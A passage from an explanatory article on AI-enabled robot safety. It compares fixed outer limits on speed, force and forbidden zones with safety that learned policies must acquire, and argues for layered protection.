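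That independence is easy to lose. Park and colleagues' filter relies on cameras and on the policy's own internal activity, so if the policy reaches for the wrong object, the filter may wrongly exempt that object. It also protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit things. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that stop work when they detect a person nearby, but warns that this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. A learned stop like this can fail for the same reasons as any other learned behaviour.

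Outer limits cannot prevent every harm, which is the argument against relying on them alone for safety. A robot could hand a toddler a knife without exceeding any limit on speed or force. Even for breakages, no single force limit suits every object. Fan and colleagues set their contact limit at 200 newtons, loosely based on a specification for robots that work beside people, while the wineglass in *OopsieVerse* breaks at just over 15 newtons. A limit low enough to protect the glass might leave the arm too weak to open a stiff drawer. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Alexander Robey says that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks, but that AI-enabled robots need several layers of protection.

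Outer limits are better used to prevent harms that simple, independent sensors can measure, such as excessive speed, excessive force or entry into a forbidden zone. Whether food is contaminated or an action is badly timed depends on what the objects are and what has happened to them, so the policy has to learn to handle those problems.

The two approaches can also support each other. Suppose engineers forbid the arm from coming within 30 cm of the laptop. An existing policy that would move the arm straight into that zone may stop at its edge and never deliver the cup, because the closest permitted action is to stay put. If the engineers retrain the policy with the zone in place, it should learn the long route, even though the reward still has no term for spills.
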